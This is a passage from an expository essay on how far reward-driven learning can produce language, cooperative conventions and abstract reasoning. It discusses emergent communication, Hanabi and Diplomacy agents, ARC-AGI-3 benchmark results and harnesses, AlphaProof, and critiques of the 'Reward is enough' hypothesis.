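With many symbols available, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a serial number for the whole object. That code is perfect for objects that already have a number but nearly useless for new ones. Even with twelve answer symbols, enough for a separate word for each property value, the agents developed a code in which the second reply had no meaning without the first.

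The agents used separate words for separate properties only when Kottur and colleagues removed the answering agent's memory and cut its vocabulary to four symbols. One question symbol then meant "shape", another "colour" and another "style", and each answer symbol had a consistent meaning for a given question. The researchers conclude that such a language is one of many good solutions, and that nothing favours it unless some constraint rules out the others.

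The test used only about 13 held-out objects, but it is still clear evidence that success at a task doesn't require anything like human language. Even the best code would be useless with a partner from outside the training, because the symbol for "shape" was set arbitrarily during training.

### Learning to follow English instructions

Reward can teach an agent English words if people build English into the reward. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues put an agent in a virtual room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction from a 59-word vocabulary, such as "striped" or the name of a shape. The agent gained a point for picking the right object and lost a point for picking the wrong one.

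With reward alone, the agent learned nothing in millions of episodes. It learned the words only when the DeepMind team also trained it to predict other things at every step, including the next image and the words of the instruction. Prediction gave the network far more to learn from, because rewards were rare and images arrived constantly.

After training on about 90% of the possible colour and shape pairs, the resulting agent could follow instructions that used the remaining pairs. It applied "larger" and "smaller" almost perfectly to shapes it had not compared before, and "lighter" and "darker" less reliably to new colours. The more words an agent knew, the faster it learned new ones. But fetching an object from a room with a particular floor colour was too hard to learn directly, so the team had to teach it in four stages.

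*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measures how much experience this kind of learning takes in a simple grid world with a small artificial subset of English. The language has few words but allows 2.48 × 10^19 different instructions, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". The researchers trained agents to a 99% success rate, using either RL or imitation of a hand-written program that could already do the tasks.

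| Task, in a single room | Episodes of RL | Demonstrations to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, with only grey boxes as distractions | 16,000–17,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
| Go to a named object among others | 0.9–1.1 million | 148,000–193,000 |
| Pick up an object, sometimes described by its location | 1.4–1.6 million | 204,000–241,000 |
| Put one object next to another | 2.2–2.7 million | 245,000–323,000 |

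If a person spent ten seconds judging each episode, teaching an agent to put things next to each other over 2.2 million episodes would take about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that learning had to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a human teacher would be practical.

In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) removed some of the inefficiency with small changes to the network, which reduced the hardest task in the table from about 3 million RL episodes to about 1 million. They also tried giving the agent pictures instead of a list of what was in each square. After they adjusted the learning rate, the pictures made no consistent difference to the number of episodes, so difficulty processing images doesn't explain why the agents needed so many.

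These experiments support the argument that learning language from reward is slow, and they do not refute the argument that word meanings are conventions set by people. In BabyAI, a program that people wrote checks whether the agent has done what the English sentence means. If they had swapped "red" and "green" in that program, the agent would have learned the swapped meanings just as well. The agent learns English from the reward, very slowly, and can learn only as much of it as the designers wrote into the program.

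### Reading the manual

Learning a language may take a lot of training, but an agent that knows one can avoid much trial and error. Reading the manual first gave people a large head start in Frostbite. S. R. K. Branavan and colleagues (2012) tried something similar with a program that plays Civilization II, a strategy game about building an empire.

One program learned to play Civilization II with help from the game's official manual. Before each move, it simulated many continuations of the game. It also learned which sentence of the manual was relevant to the current situation and how that sentence should affect its choice. It had no labelled examples of correct readings and learned from the results of its simulated games. It won over 65% of its games against the built-in opponent, 34 percentage points more than a version without the manual.

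In an earlier form of the experiment, unrelated text also raised the program's win rate, though by less than the manual did, so not all of the gain came from reading. The program used a grammar parser that others had trained on sentences people had analysed by hand, so it didn't learn English grammar by playing.

Yue Wu and colleagues applied the idea to Atari in 2023. A pretrained language model answered questions about a game's manual, such as whether hitting a certain object was good or bad. The agent received an extra reward or penalty as soon as it touched that object. In Skiing, this early feedback removed much of the difficulty of the delayed penalty. Wu's team reported that their agent needed a thousandth of the frames that Agent57 used, which would be about 80 million instead of 78 billion.

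That is probably the most favourable game for this comparison, because Agent57 was exceptionally slow at it. The result still shows that one page of human writing can replace decades of play. The agent could use the page only because the language model had already learned to read from a large body of human text.

### Hanabi with strangers

Conventions also matter when people cooperate without speaking. The card game Hanabi has become the usual test of this. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Together the players must lay down cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use up a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game.

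Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". This convention works if both partners share it, but a mismatch can ruin the game.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by self-play, using the best RL method then available for Hanabi. An agent averaged 23.97 points with its own training partner but only 2.52 with one of the other 11. In one mismatched pair, the same colour hint meant "discard your first card" in one agent's convention and "play your second" in the other's. Training with other-play, which randomly relabelled the colours, raised the average score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32. The average reached 22.07 when agents also learned to predict whether each of their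 cards was playable.

The team then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with other agents trained in the same way, so agents trained by one method can play well together and still play poorly with people. The result for other-play is encouraging, but the sample was small, the players were not experts, and they lost all three lives in 45% of their games with that agent.

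#### What people's hints convey

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measured how much players rely on conventions. For every card played, they calculated the probability that it would be a mistake, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compared the average of these probabilities with the actual share of mistakes:

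$$\Delta = \text{expected mistake rate} - \text{actual mistake rate}$$

If players using only the literal information would make mistakes in 40% of plays, but they actually make them in 14%, the gap is 26 percentage points. A large gap suggests that players are getting information from somewhere else, most likely conventions, though a partner who simply chooses to hint at playable cards also produces a large gap.

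In 425 human games from an online site, the gap was 26.2 points. Fukushima and Puphal compared this with the gaps for five levels of agents. Researchers had trained the lowest level to take past moves literally, and each higher level could infer more from the moves of the level below. The gap rose from 1.6 points at the lowest level to 21.7 at the highest.

The remaining difference came mostly from one kind of hint, which identifies one card but signals the partner to play another. When people played a card after such a colour hint, they beat the literal prediction by 61 points, while the highest level of agent beat it by 14 and rarely made such plays. The site's players learn this convention from their community, which publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to newcomers, rather than rediscovering it themselves.

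Human conventions are not necessarily better. In Hanabi, the agents at the highest level averaged 24.16 points and the people averaged 18.52. An agent can therefore be excellent at the game and still have conventions that a good human player wouldn't recognise, so skill alone is not enough for it to cooperate with that player.

#### Language models and new conventions

Language models are trained on text about human conventions, but this doesn't determine what they should do when no convention exists. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Without an agreed meaning for the light, a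 guess based on it scores 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net score of 5.

Most leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" naturally meant "cat", while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it naturally meant "dog". Pairs of different models averaged well below 5 points. The much smaller Qwen3-14B usually chose the safe option. When the team told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it did worse and almost always turned the light on, regardless of which animal it saw.

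In this particular game, the agents consistently removed the wall once they had a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. So the models can follow the reasoning if someone points it out. Newer models are not reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Pretraining could teach these models what "cat" means because people had already agreed on it, but it could not teach them a convention about the light because none existed.

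### Overcooked

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen, put ingredients in a pot and serve the soup. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version to study how AI agents cooperate with people. In one kitchen, a ring-shaped corridor forces the cooks to go round in the same direction, and either direction works. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, whose habits they had not encountered in training. Agents trained with a model of human play, which was built from recorded games, generally did better with real people.

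DJ Strouse and colleagues (2021) got better results without human data. They trained a varied group of partners by self-play and included copies saved early in training, when the partners were still clumsy. Then they trained a new agent to cook with all of them. People scored more with this agent than with one trained on a model of human play, and they preferred it as a partner.

Overcooked is evidence that self-play can prepare an agent to work with people. It worked there because a small kitchen allows only a few sensible ways to make soup. A varied set of partners will include some who go clockwise and some who go anticlockwise, and the agent can watch which way its partner is going. The same method would not cover a vocabulary of even 20 words, which can be matched with 20 meanings in about 2 × 10^18 equally good ways. It might train an agent to learn a partner's words quickly, but the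 partner would still have to provide them.

### Diplomacy

Self-play has a better guarantee in games like chess. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent. An agent that gets close to that strategy doesn't need to know how people usually play. This guarantee doesn't hold when players can gain by helping each other.

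Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, has seven players who form and break alliances. They write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. All units are equally strong, so an army can drive out a defender only with support from another unit, which may belong to the same player or to an ally. A player with few units therefore often depends on allies. Some competitions forbid messages, but even then players communicate through their moves.

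In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent called DORA from scratch to play Diplomacy without messages. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it did poorly against six agents that had learned from human games, but an agent trained on human games also did badly against six copies of DORA. Each kind of agent had learned a way of playing that worked among its own kind. Weak play by DORA would explain only the first result.

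The next agents from the same company kept close to human play while looking for improvements on it. In its simplest form, their rule for choosing a move was

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would make move $a$, according to a network trained on human games, and $Q(a)$ is the move's predicted value. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly to prefer human-like moves. If people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and both have the same value, the agent chooses them in the same proportions. The rarer move has to be better by about 2.2 times $\lambda$ before the agent plays both equally often. In 2022, an agent built on this idea ranked first in a tournament without messages against 62 people.

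Cicero, which Meta (formerly Facebook) presented later that year, also negotiated in English. A planning module predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages that fitted those plans. The model had learned first from general text and then from about 40,000 human games with messages. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

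Cicero used self-play to estimate how good a position was, but it learned from human records what an offer of support means and how people react to a broken promise. The comparison with DORA is fairly strong evidence that the human data supplied something that more self-play would not have, though it doesn't show that an agent needed 40,000 games to learn it.

### Could a language emerge from reward?

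Human language first arose without a teacher, among creatures who gained from coordinating with each other. The DeepMind paper "Reward is enough" suggests that a sufficiently rich environment could lead machines to develop language too. More recently, deaf children in Nicaragua who came together in new schools from the late 1970s developed a sign language with its own grammar, though nobody had taught them one. But those children had human brains, so their success isn't evidence that a general-purpose learner would do the same.

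Kottur and colleagues' results are compatible with the optimistic view. Their agents could give each object a serial number because there were only 64 objects. In a world with billions of situations worth describing, no agent could learn a separate code for each, and a language with reusable words might be the easiest solution left. Some researchers have therefore moved beyond guessing games. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), for example, studies language that emerges when agents forage for food together.

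Success would answer the cost argument but not the convention argument, because a society of agents might develop a language as expressive as Portuguese that no Portuguese speaker would understand. Defenders can reply that the rich environment should include people, whose reactions would reward the agent for using their words correctly. This may well work, but people would then be supplying the conventions, and their time would limit how much the agent could practise. A simulator could replace them only if someone had first built realistic speakers into it, presumably from records of human language.

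A convincing experiment would start with agents that had seen no human text and received no reward for talking itself. They would have to develop a language that could express new combinations of ideas, describe things neither speaker could see, and be learned by newcomers from the other agents. The most useful test would then be to have people teach them English. If they needed far fewer conversations than agents that had never had a language, they would have learned a good deal about language in general from reward, and would need people mainly to teach them the particular words.

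A little evidence of this kind comes from Shunyu Yao and colleagues (2022), who trained networks on two million symbols of an invented code before giving them a small amount of human text. Across ten human languages, the networks' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain they are about the next word, was 24.6% lower on average than without the earlier training on the code. However, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky (2020) found that training on music also helps a network predict human language, so some of the benefit may come from practice with any structured sequence, whether or not it means anything.

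## Abstract reasoning and the discovery of rules

Training on music can help a network predict human language only if the two share some underlying structure. Abstract reasoning means finding a relation that holds across things that look or sound different and applying it to a new case. Someone who has seen a red key open a red door and a blue key open a blue door can guess that a green key opens a green door. She can use the same relation, matching, to choose a plug for a socket.

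### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which distinguishes skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system does a task. Intelligence, in Chollet's definition, is how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it had. In simplified form,

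$$\text{intelligence} \propto \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

where $GD$ is the difficulty of generalising (how far the task departs from what the system has already met), $P$ is its prior knowledge and $E$ is its experience of the task. With invented numbers, take two agents that reach the same score on a task with a difficulty of 1, and give both a prior of 1. If one needed 1 unit of experience and the other 99, their results are 0.5 and 0.01.

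A high game score measures only skill, which developers can produce by writing the strategy into the program, as Deep Blue's did, or by letting the agent practise for 39 days. DQN also played the same game in testing as in training, so it had very little to generalise to, and even a fast learner would have earned little credit under Chollet's measure. His full formula relies on the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly, so it is mainly a guide to designing tests.

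For many purposes, only skill matters. Laboratory technicians who need blood cells counted don't care how long the program trained. Learning efficiency matters when a task is so new that nobody has had time to train a system for it.

### Relations learned from play

In 2018, Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether an agent could learn a relation from pixels and reward. Their game, Box-World, is a room containing coloured keys and locked boxes. A loose key is one pixel, and a box is two pixels that show the colours of its lock and the key inside. Opening a box uses up a key, and opening the wrong one makes the level unsolvable, so the agent has to work out which chain of boxes leads to the gem.

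The network turned the picture into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers, and then compared every cell with every other. It computed a vector $q_i$ from cell $i$ and a vector $k_j$ from cell $j$, both of length $d$, and gave cell $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

in the new description of cell $i$. Training can shape the vectors so that a lock and a key of the same colour give each other a large weight. The operation is called self-attention, and the networks behind modern language models apply it to words.

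| Levels solved | With self-attention | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Levels like those in training | Over 98% | Under 75% |
| A chain of 6 boxes, longer than in training | Over 88% | 5% |
| A chain of 8 or 10 boxes | Over 88% | 0% |
| Pairs of key and lock that training had never required | 97% | 13% |

This is good evidence that an agent can learn a relation by trial and error and extend it to new cases from the same game. But Zambaldi's team built a comparison of all pairs of cells into the agent, which suits a game about matching. They also made the objects easy to find by drawing each one as one or two pixels, and they rewarded the agent for each correct box as well as for the gem.

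*A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (Doumas et al., 2022) presents a model designed to transfer relations from one game to another. The model compares objects by properties such as size and position, and learns relations such as "higher" that it can apply to any pair of objects. It learned Breakout by RL, in effect learning to move the paddle to whichever side the ball was on. In Pong, the paddle moves up and down instead. The model used analogy to match "further right" in Breakout with "higher" in Pong, and it played Pong well on its first attempt, while deep networks trained on Breakout did not.

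The model learned relations from unlabelled examples, but other software located the objects in the pixels and supplied their positions. Its design also included the ability to store a relation separately from the objects it relates and to search for analogies. Breakout and Pong are very similar in structure, so the experiment shows that a model with these built-in abilities can transfer learning between similar games, but not whether it can do so between games that differ more.

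Structure of this kind also helps within a game. Delfosse and colleagues report that the agents with readable rules lost about 20% of their performance overall on HackAtari's altered games, the smallest loss of any agent tested.

### Puzzles, then games without instructions

Chollet published a test along with his definition. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that people need about 30 seconds per puzzle and that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best models now solve 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

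The foundation suspects that practice on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. While working on its puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, which is the code ARC uses, although the prompt had not mentioned it. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports competitive results from networks with only seven million weights and no pretraining, so solving the puzzles doesn't always require a vast store of human text.

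ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

The foundation set up a small game studio to make 135 of these games. It published 25 and keeps 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its contest. The designers could rely on basic expectations about objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals, but they avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected a game as too familiar if one program could solve both it and another game in less than half the length of two separate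 programs. Except on the easy opening levels, a player making random moves was supposed to beat a level less than once in 10,000 tries.

### Scoring by actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1 for agents that beat the human figure. An unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as a person therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

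The human figures come from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, for a median of 7.4 minutes. The figure $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished the level, so it leaves out people who got stuck. The often repeated claim that humans solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten finished each one, so a typical person might not finish them all.

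The choice of baseline affects the scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25% under the launch rules, which used the second-best of the ten players as the baseline. After the foundation changed the baseline to the median in April, it listed the same model at 0.50%.

The limit on actions almost rules out ordinary Atari-style learning. People needed about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so a model may take at most 250. After 250 decisions, the 2013 DQN was still choosing more than 99% of its actions at random.

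### The 2025 preview contest

Under looser rules, an agent that learned from its own actions did win a preview contest, which the foundation held in July and August 2025 with three public games and three hidden ones. The agent was StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, a Swiss research company. It trained a small convolutional network to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those actions more often, which avoided thousands of clicks on cells that did nothing. The second-place program mapped every screen it had seen and the actions that connected them.

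Both programs searched for a winning combination without working out what the game was about, and they had plenty of time to search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that entries could take up to 96,000 steps per game, and that the contest ranked them by levels completed, using the number of actions only to break ties.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes StochasticGoose's score of 12.58% as action efficiency. That description fits the results better than reading the score as the share of levels completed, because StochasticGoose finished 18 levels across three games of eight to ten levels each, which is at least 60% of them. The survey also reports that more than 1,200 people played the preview games, mostly with success.

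So the games contain enough information for a network to make progress from scratch, but ordinary trial and error uses far more actions than a person does. In that respect the difficulty is inefficiency, which a useful prior should reduce.

### From 0.5% to 100%

Pretrained models had such a prior, but at first they scored lower than StochasticGoose had on its easier test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol became the first verified frontier model to beat a whole game. Scores then rose rapidly.

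| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
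| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was only time to test the model at its "High" reasoning setting, so 30.16% may understate what it could do. The harness for GPT-6.2 comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Success at the static puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games. The model Inkling 2 Small solved 96.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 in November, but ARC Prize lists it at 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A puzzle presents all the evidence at once, while a game requires the player to decide which experiment to try next and remember what happened.

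Methods changed within a year in the foundation's contest, which requires programs to run without an internet connection. By the middle of 2026, Tufa Labs was leading with a small open language model called The Duck, which treats each game as a programming problem (ARC Prize, 2026). The Duck reasons about the game, writes and runs Python, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Tufa Labs won the final contest in December with 72.56%. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), puts the second entry 1.40 points behind in a field of 4,923 teams.

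### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A harness is the software that shows the game to a model and passes the model's actions back to the game. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter used features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and to condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

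The adapter contains no strategies for the games, so the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% comes mostly from better memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports the model's scores at different reasoning settings. With reasoning switched off, the model still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness.

The right figure to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared 99.9% with 7.8%. Sol also scored higher with OpenAI's settings, reaching 38.3% with retained reasoning according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI claimed only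 a tripling in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it usually needs about as few actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

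An agent that finished every level but used 26% more actions than people would also score 62.7%, so the score is not the percentage of games solved. But frontier models play efficiently once they understand a game, so unfinished levels probably account for most of the missing points. The score also excludes thinking time and money. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

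### Did the models discover the rules?

Astra's notes suggest that it did. They recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should follow, in a compact algebraic shorthand that the model invented as it played. In another test, where it could also run code, it wrote three programs for a maze game with guards and patrols. One found routes, another handled combat and a third predicted the patrols, and Astra checked the predictions against what happened. EMPA, the theory-building program that learned simple games about as quickly as people, worked in a similar way, but people had written the language for its theories.

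Some agents on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* have to do this kind of checking. Retrodict, for example, must show that a proposed rule reproduces everything it has already seen before it takes another action based on that rule. Its 99.9% score is self-reported and comes from the public games, and ARC Prize does not count scores on those games as evidence of general progress.

Some of the models' early failures may have come from trouble perceiving the games rather than discovering their rules. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that seeing the grid was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game when given a harness designed around such games. On another game, the same harness left it at 0%. But the harness let the model process the grid with Python, which could have helped it perceive the game as well as plan. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an attempt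 to separate the two by rebuilding five public games with short strings of text instead of pictures. In these versions, people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. Five loose copies can't settle the question, but they suggest that part of the original gap between people and models came from vision and spatial reasoning.

Practice is harder to rule out. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes within a game, while Chollet's definition also counts the knowledge and experience the model already had. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and its score would then reflect that practice as well as how efficiently it learns. The foundation tried to prevent this by making the private games unlike the public ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility of training aimed at the format, and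 reports that Opus 5 gained less on a private test of other puzzle games. This is a reason for caution about the size of the ARC-AGI-3 gain, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 trained on similar games.

The results refute the claim that machines cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people, at least for games of this kind. ARC Prize says it doesn't regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The results are much weaker evidence for Atari-style learning, because the models had learned from vast amounts of human text and code before playing, and their weights didn't change as they played.

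### Mathematics as a game

The strongest case for learning abstract reasoning from reward comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line.

The position in this game is a list of known facts and a goal. A move is a line of Lean code, called a tactic, which simplifies the goal or splits it into parts. Suppose the known facts are $a = 2m$ and $b = 2n$, for whole numbers $m$ and $n$, and the goal is to prove that $a + b$ is even. The player might use one tactic to supply $m + n$ as half of the sum, which leaves the goal $a + b = 2(m+n)$. Another tactic finishes the proof by algebra. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the game ends when no goals remain. The player loses a point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

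AlphaProof searches through possible tactics much as AlphaZero searches through chess moves, using a neural network to suggest tactics and estimate how far it is from a complete proof. It then trains on the proofs it finds. For the hardest problems, it also generates many variations and practises on those first.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved completely. A second system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

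AlphaProof learned from reward which tactics lead to finished proofs, including proofs that no person had written down. This counts against Toby Walsh's doubt in 2015 about deep learning and theorem proving. But its network had first trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Without this training, it would have been entering random characters into a proof checker, with about as little chance of success as the agent that produces words at random.

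The practice problems also came from people. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. AlphaZero didn't need a collection like this, because every chess game starts from the same position and AlphaZero's opponent improves along with it.

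AlphaProof therefore had knowledge of mathematics from pretraining and an exact check on its proofs from Lean. *ARC-AGI-3* names the same two conditions, knowledge of the field and exact feedback, for automating a field with today's reasoning models. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it provides no reward signal for choosing a theorem worth proving.

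## Tasks without a score or a simulator

An Atari game in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) has a score, runs in a fast simulator and can be restarted at any time. Atari-style learning assumes all three, which limits its use for human work, where most tasks offer little of this. Many tasks, such as choosing a theorem worth proving, have no known score.

A writer gets no score after each sentence. She can start again as often as she likes, but somebody has to read the result. An examiner who takes ten minutes to mark an essay can mark 12,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours. DQN received about 50 million reward signals per game, most of them zero, and the examiner would need more than 4,000 years to give that many marks.

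A mediator can't start again. If her first proposal insults one side, both sides will remember it at the next meeting. She may not find out for years whether a settlement holds, and no program can simulate how the two parties will behave to check.

### "Reward is enough"

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind argued in "Reward is enough" that a score is, in a sense, all that intelligence requires. Their argument has roughly four steps:

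1. A single number, added up over time, can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. In a rich enough environment, earning a lot of even a simple reward takes many different abilities.
3. An agent that is very good at earning reward must therefore have those abilities, and nobody has to set a separate goal for each one.
4. RL is a general way of learning to earn reward, so a powerful RL agent in a rich environment could develop general intelligence.

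"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, and set up a company.

The inference from the third step to the fourth is weak. If persuasion is the best way to get pebbles, then the best possible pebble collector is persuasive. But an agent that starts by moving its arm at random may never learn to speak. It may learn to pick up the nearest pebbles and then stop improving. DQN had the same problem on a smaller scale in Montezuma's Revenge, where a high score requires planning but training on the score didn't produce any.

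Silver and colleagues admit they can't guarantee how much experience an agent would need. Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that they offer no specific evidence and mostly repeat that the abilities we observe are consistent with maximising reward. That complaint is fair if the paper is a plan for building machines, but the paper can also be read more modestly. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, introduces the hypothesis as a claim that reward may be enough to "understand" intelligence. An explanation of why abilities are useful could be correct even if no practical algorithm acquires them from reward alone.

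### One number for several aims

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that most real decisions involve several conflicting aims. The usual way to combine these into one reward is to multiply each aim by a weight and add the results, but some reasonable compromises never get the highest total, whatever the weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mediator can propose three settlements. The first satisfies one neighbour completely and the other not at all, for scores of 10 and 0. The second does the reverse. The third gives both a 4. If the first neighbour's satisfaction has weight $w$ and the second's has weight $1-w$, the three settlements are worth

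$$10w, \qquad 10(1-w), \qquad 4$$

One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum will never propose the compromise.

A single number can still favour the compromise. If the reward equals the satisfaction of the less satisfied neighbour, the options score 0, 0 and 4. The objection rules out weighted sums, but a designer who knows what she wants from a settlement can often write a different formula. Vamplew and colleagues give a more practical reason to keep the aims separate. An agent that learns how each action affects each aim can adjust when the priorities change, while an agent that has only seen the combined number has to learn again. This is similar to the Frostbite argument about new goals.

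*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward for each step, with suitable discounting, can match a person's preferences between possible courses of events if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. One is that the person can compare any two outcomes, even if only to judge them equally good. A mediator who can't say how much justice to give up for the sake of mercy doesn't meet that condition.

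Another condition, independence, rules out some ordinary budgets. For example, an office might have to stay within its energy budget on average. A frugal day uses exactly the budget and scores 1 for comfort, while a lavish day scores 10 but goes one unit over. If every day must be of the same type, the manager has to choose frugal days. But if the office is empty on half of all days and uses one unit less than the budget on each, lavish days on the other half fit within the average, and the manager prefers them. No fixed reward for each type of day can produce both choices, because adding the same empty days to both options can't change which has the higher average reward.

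The manager's preferences may break a standard rule of rational choice, as Bowling and colleagues would say, but offices do have annual budgets. Engineers can keep to a budget by adding a penalty for energy use and adjusting its size until average use is within the limit.

### A task that no simple reward can express

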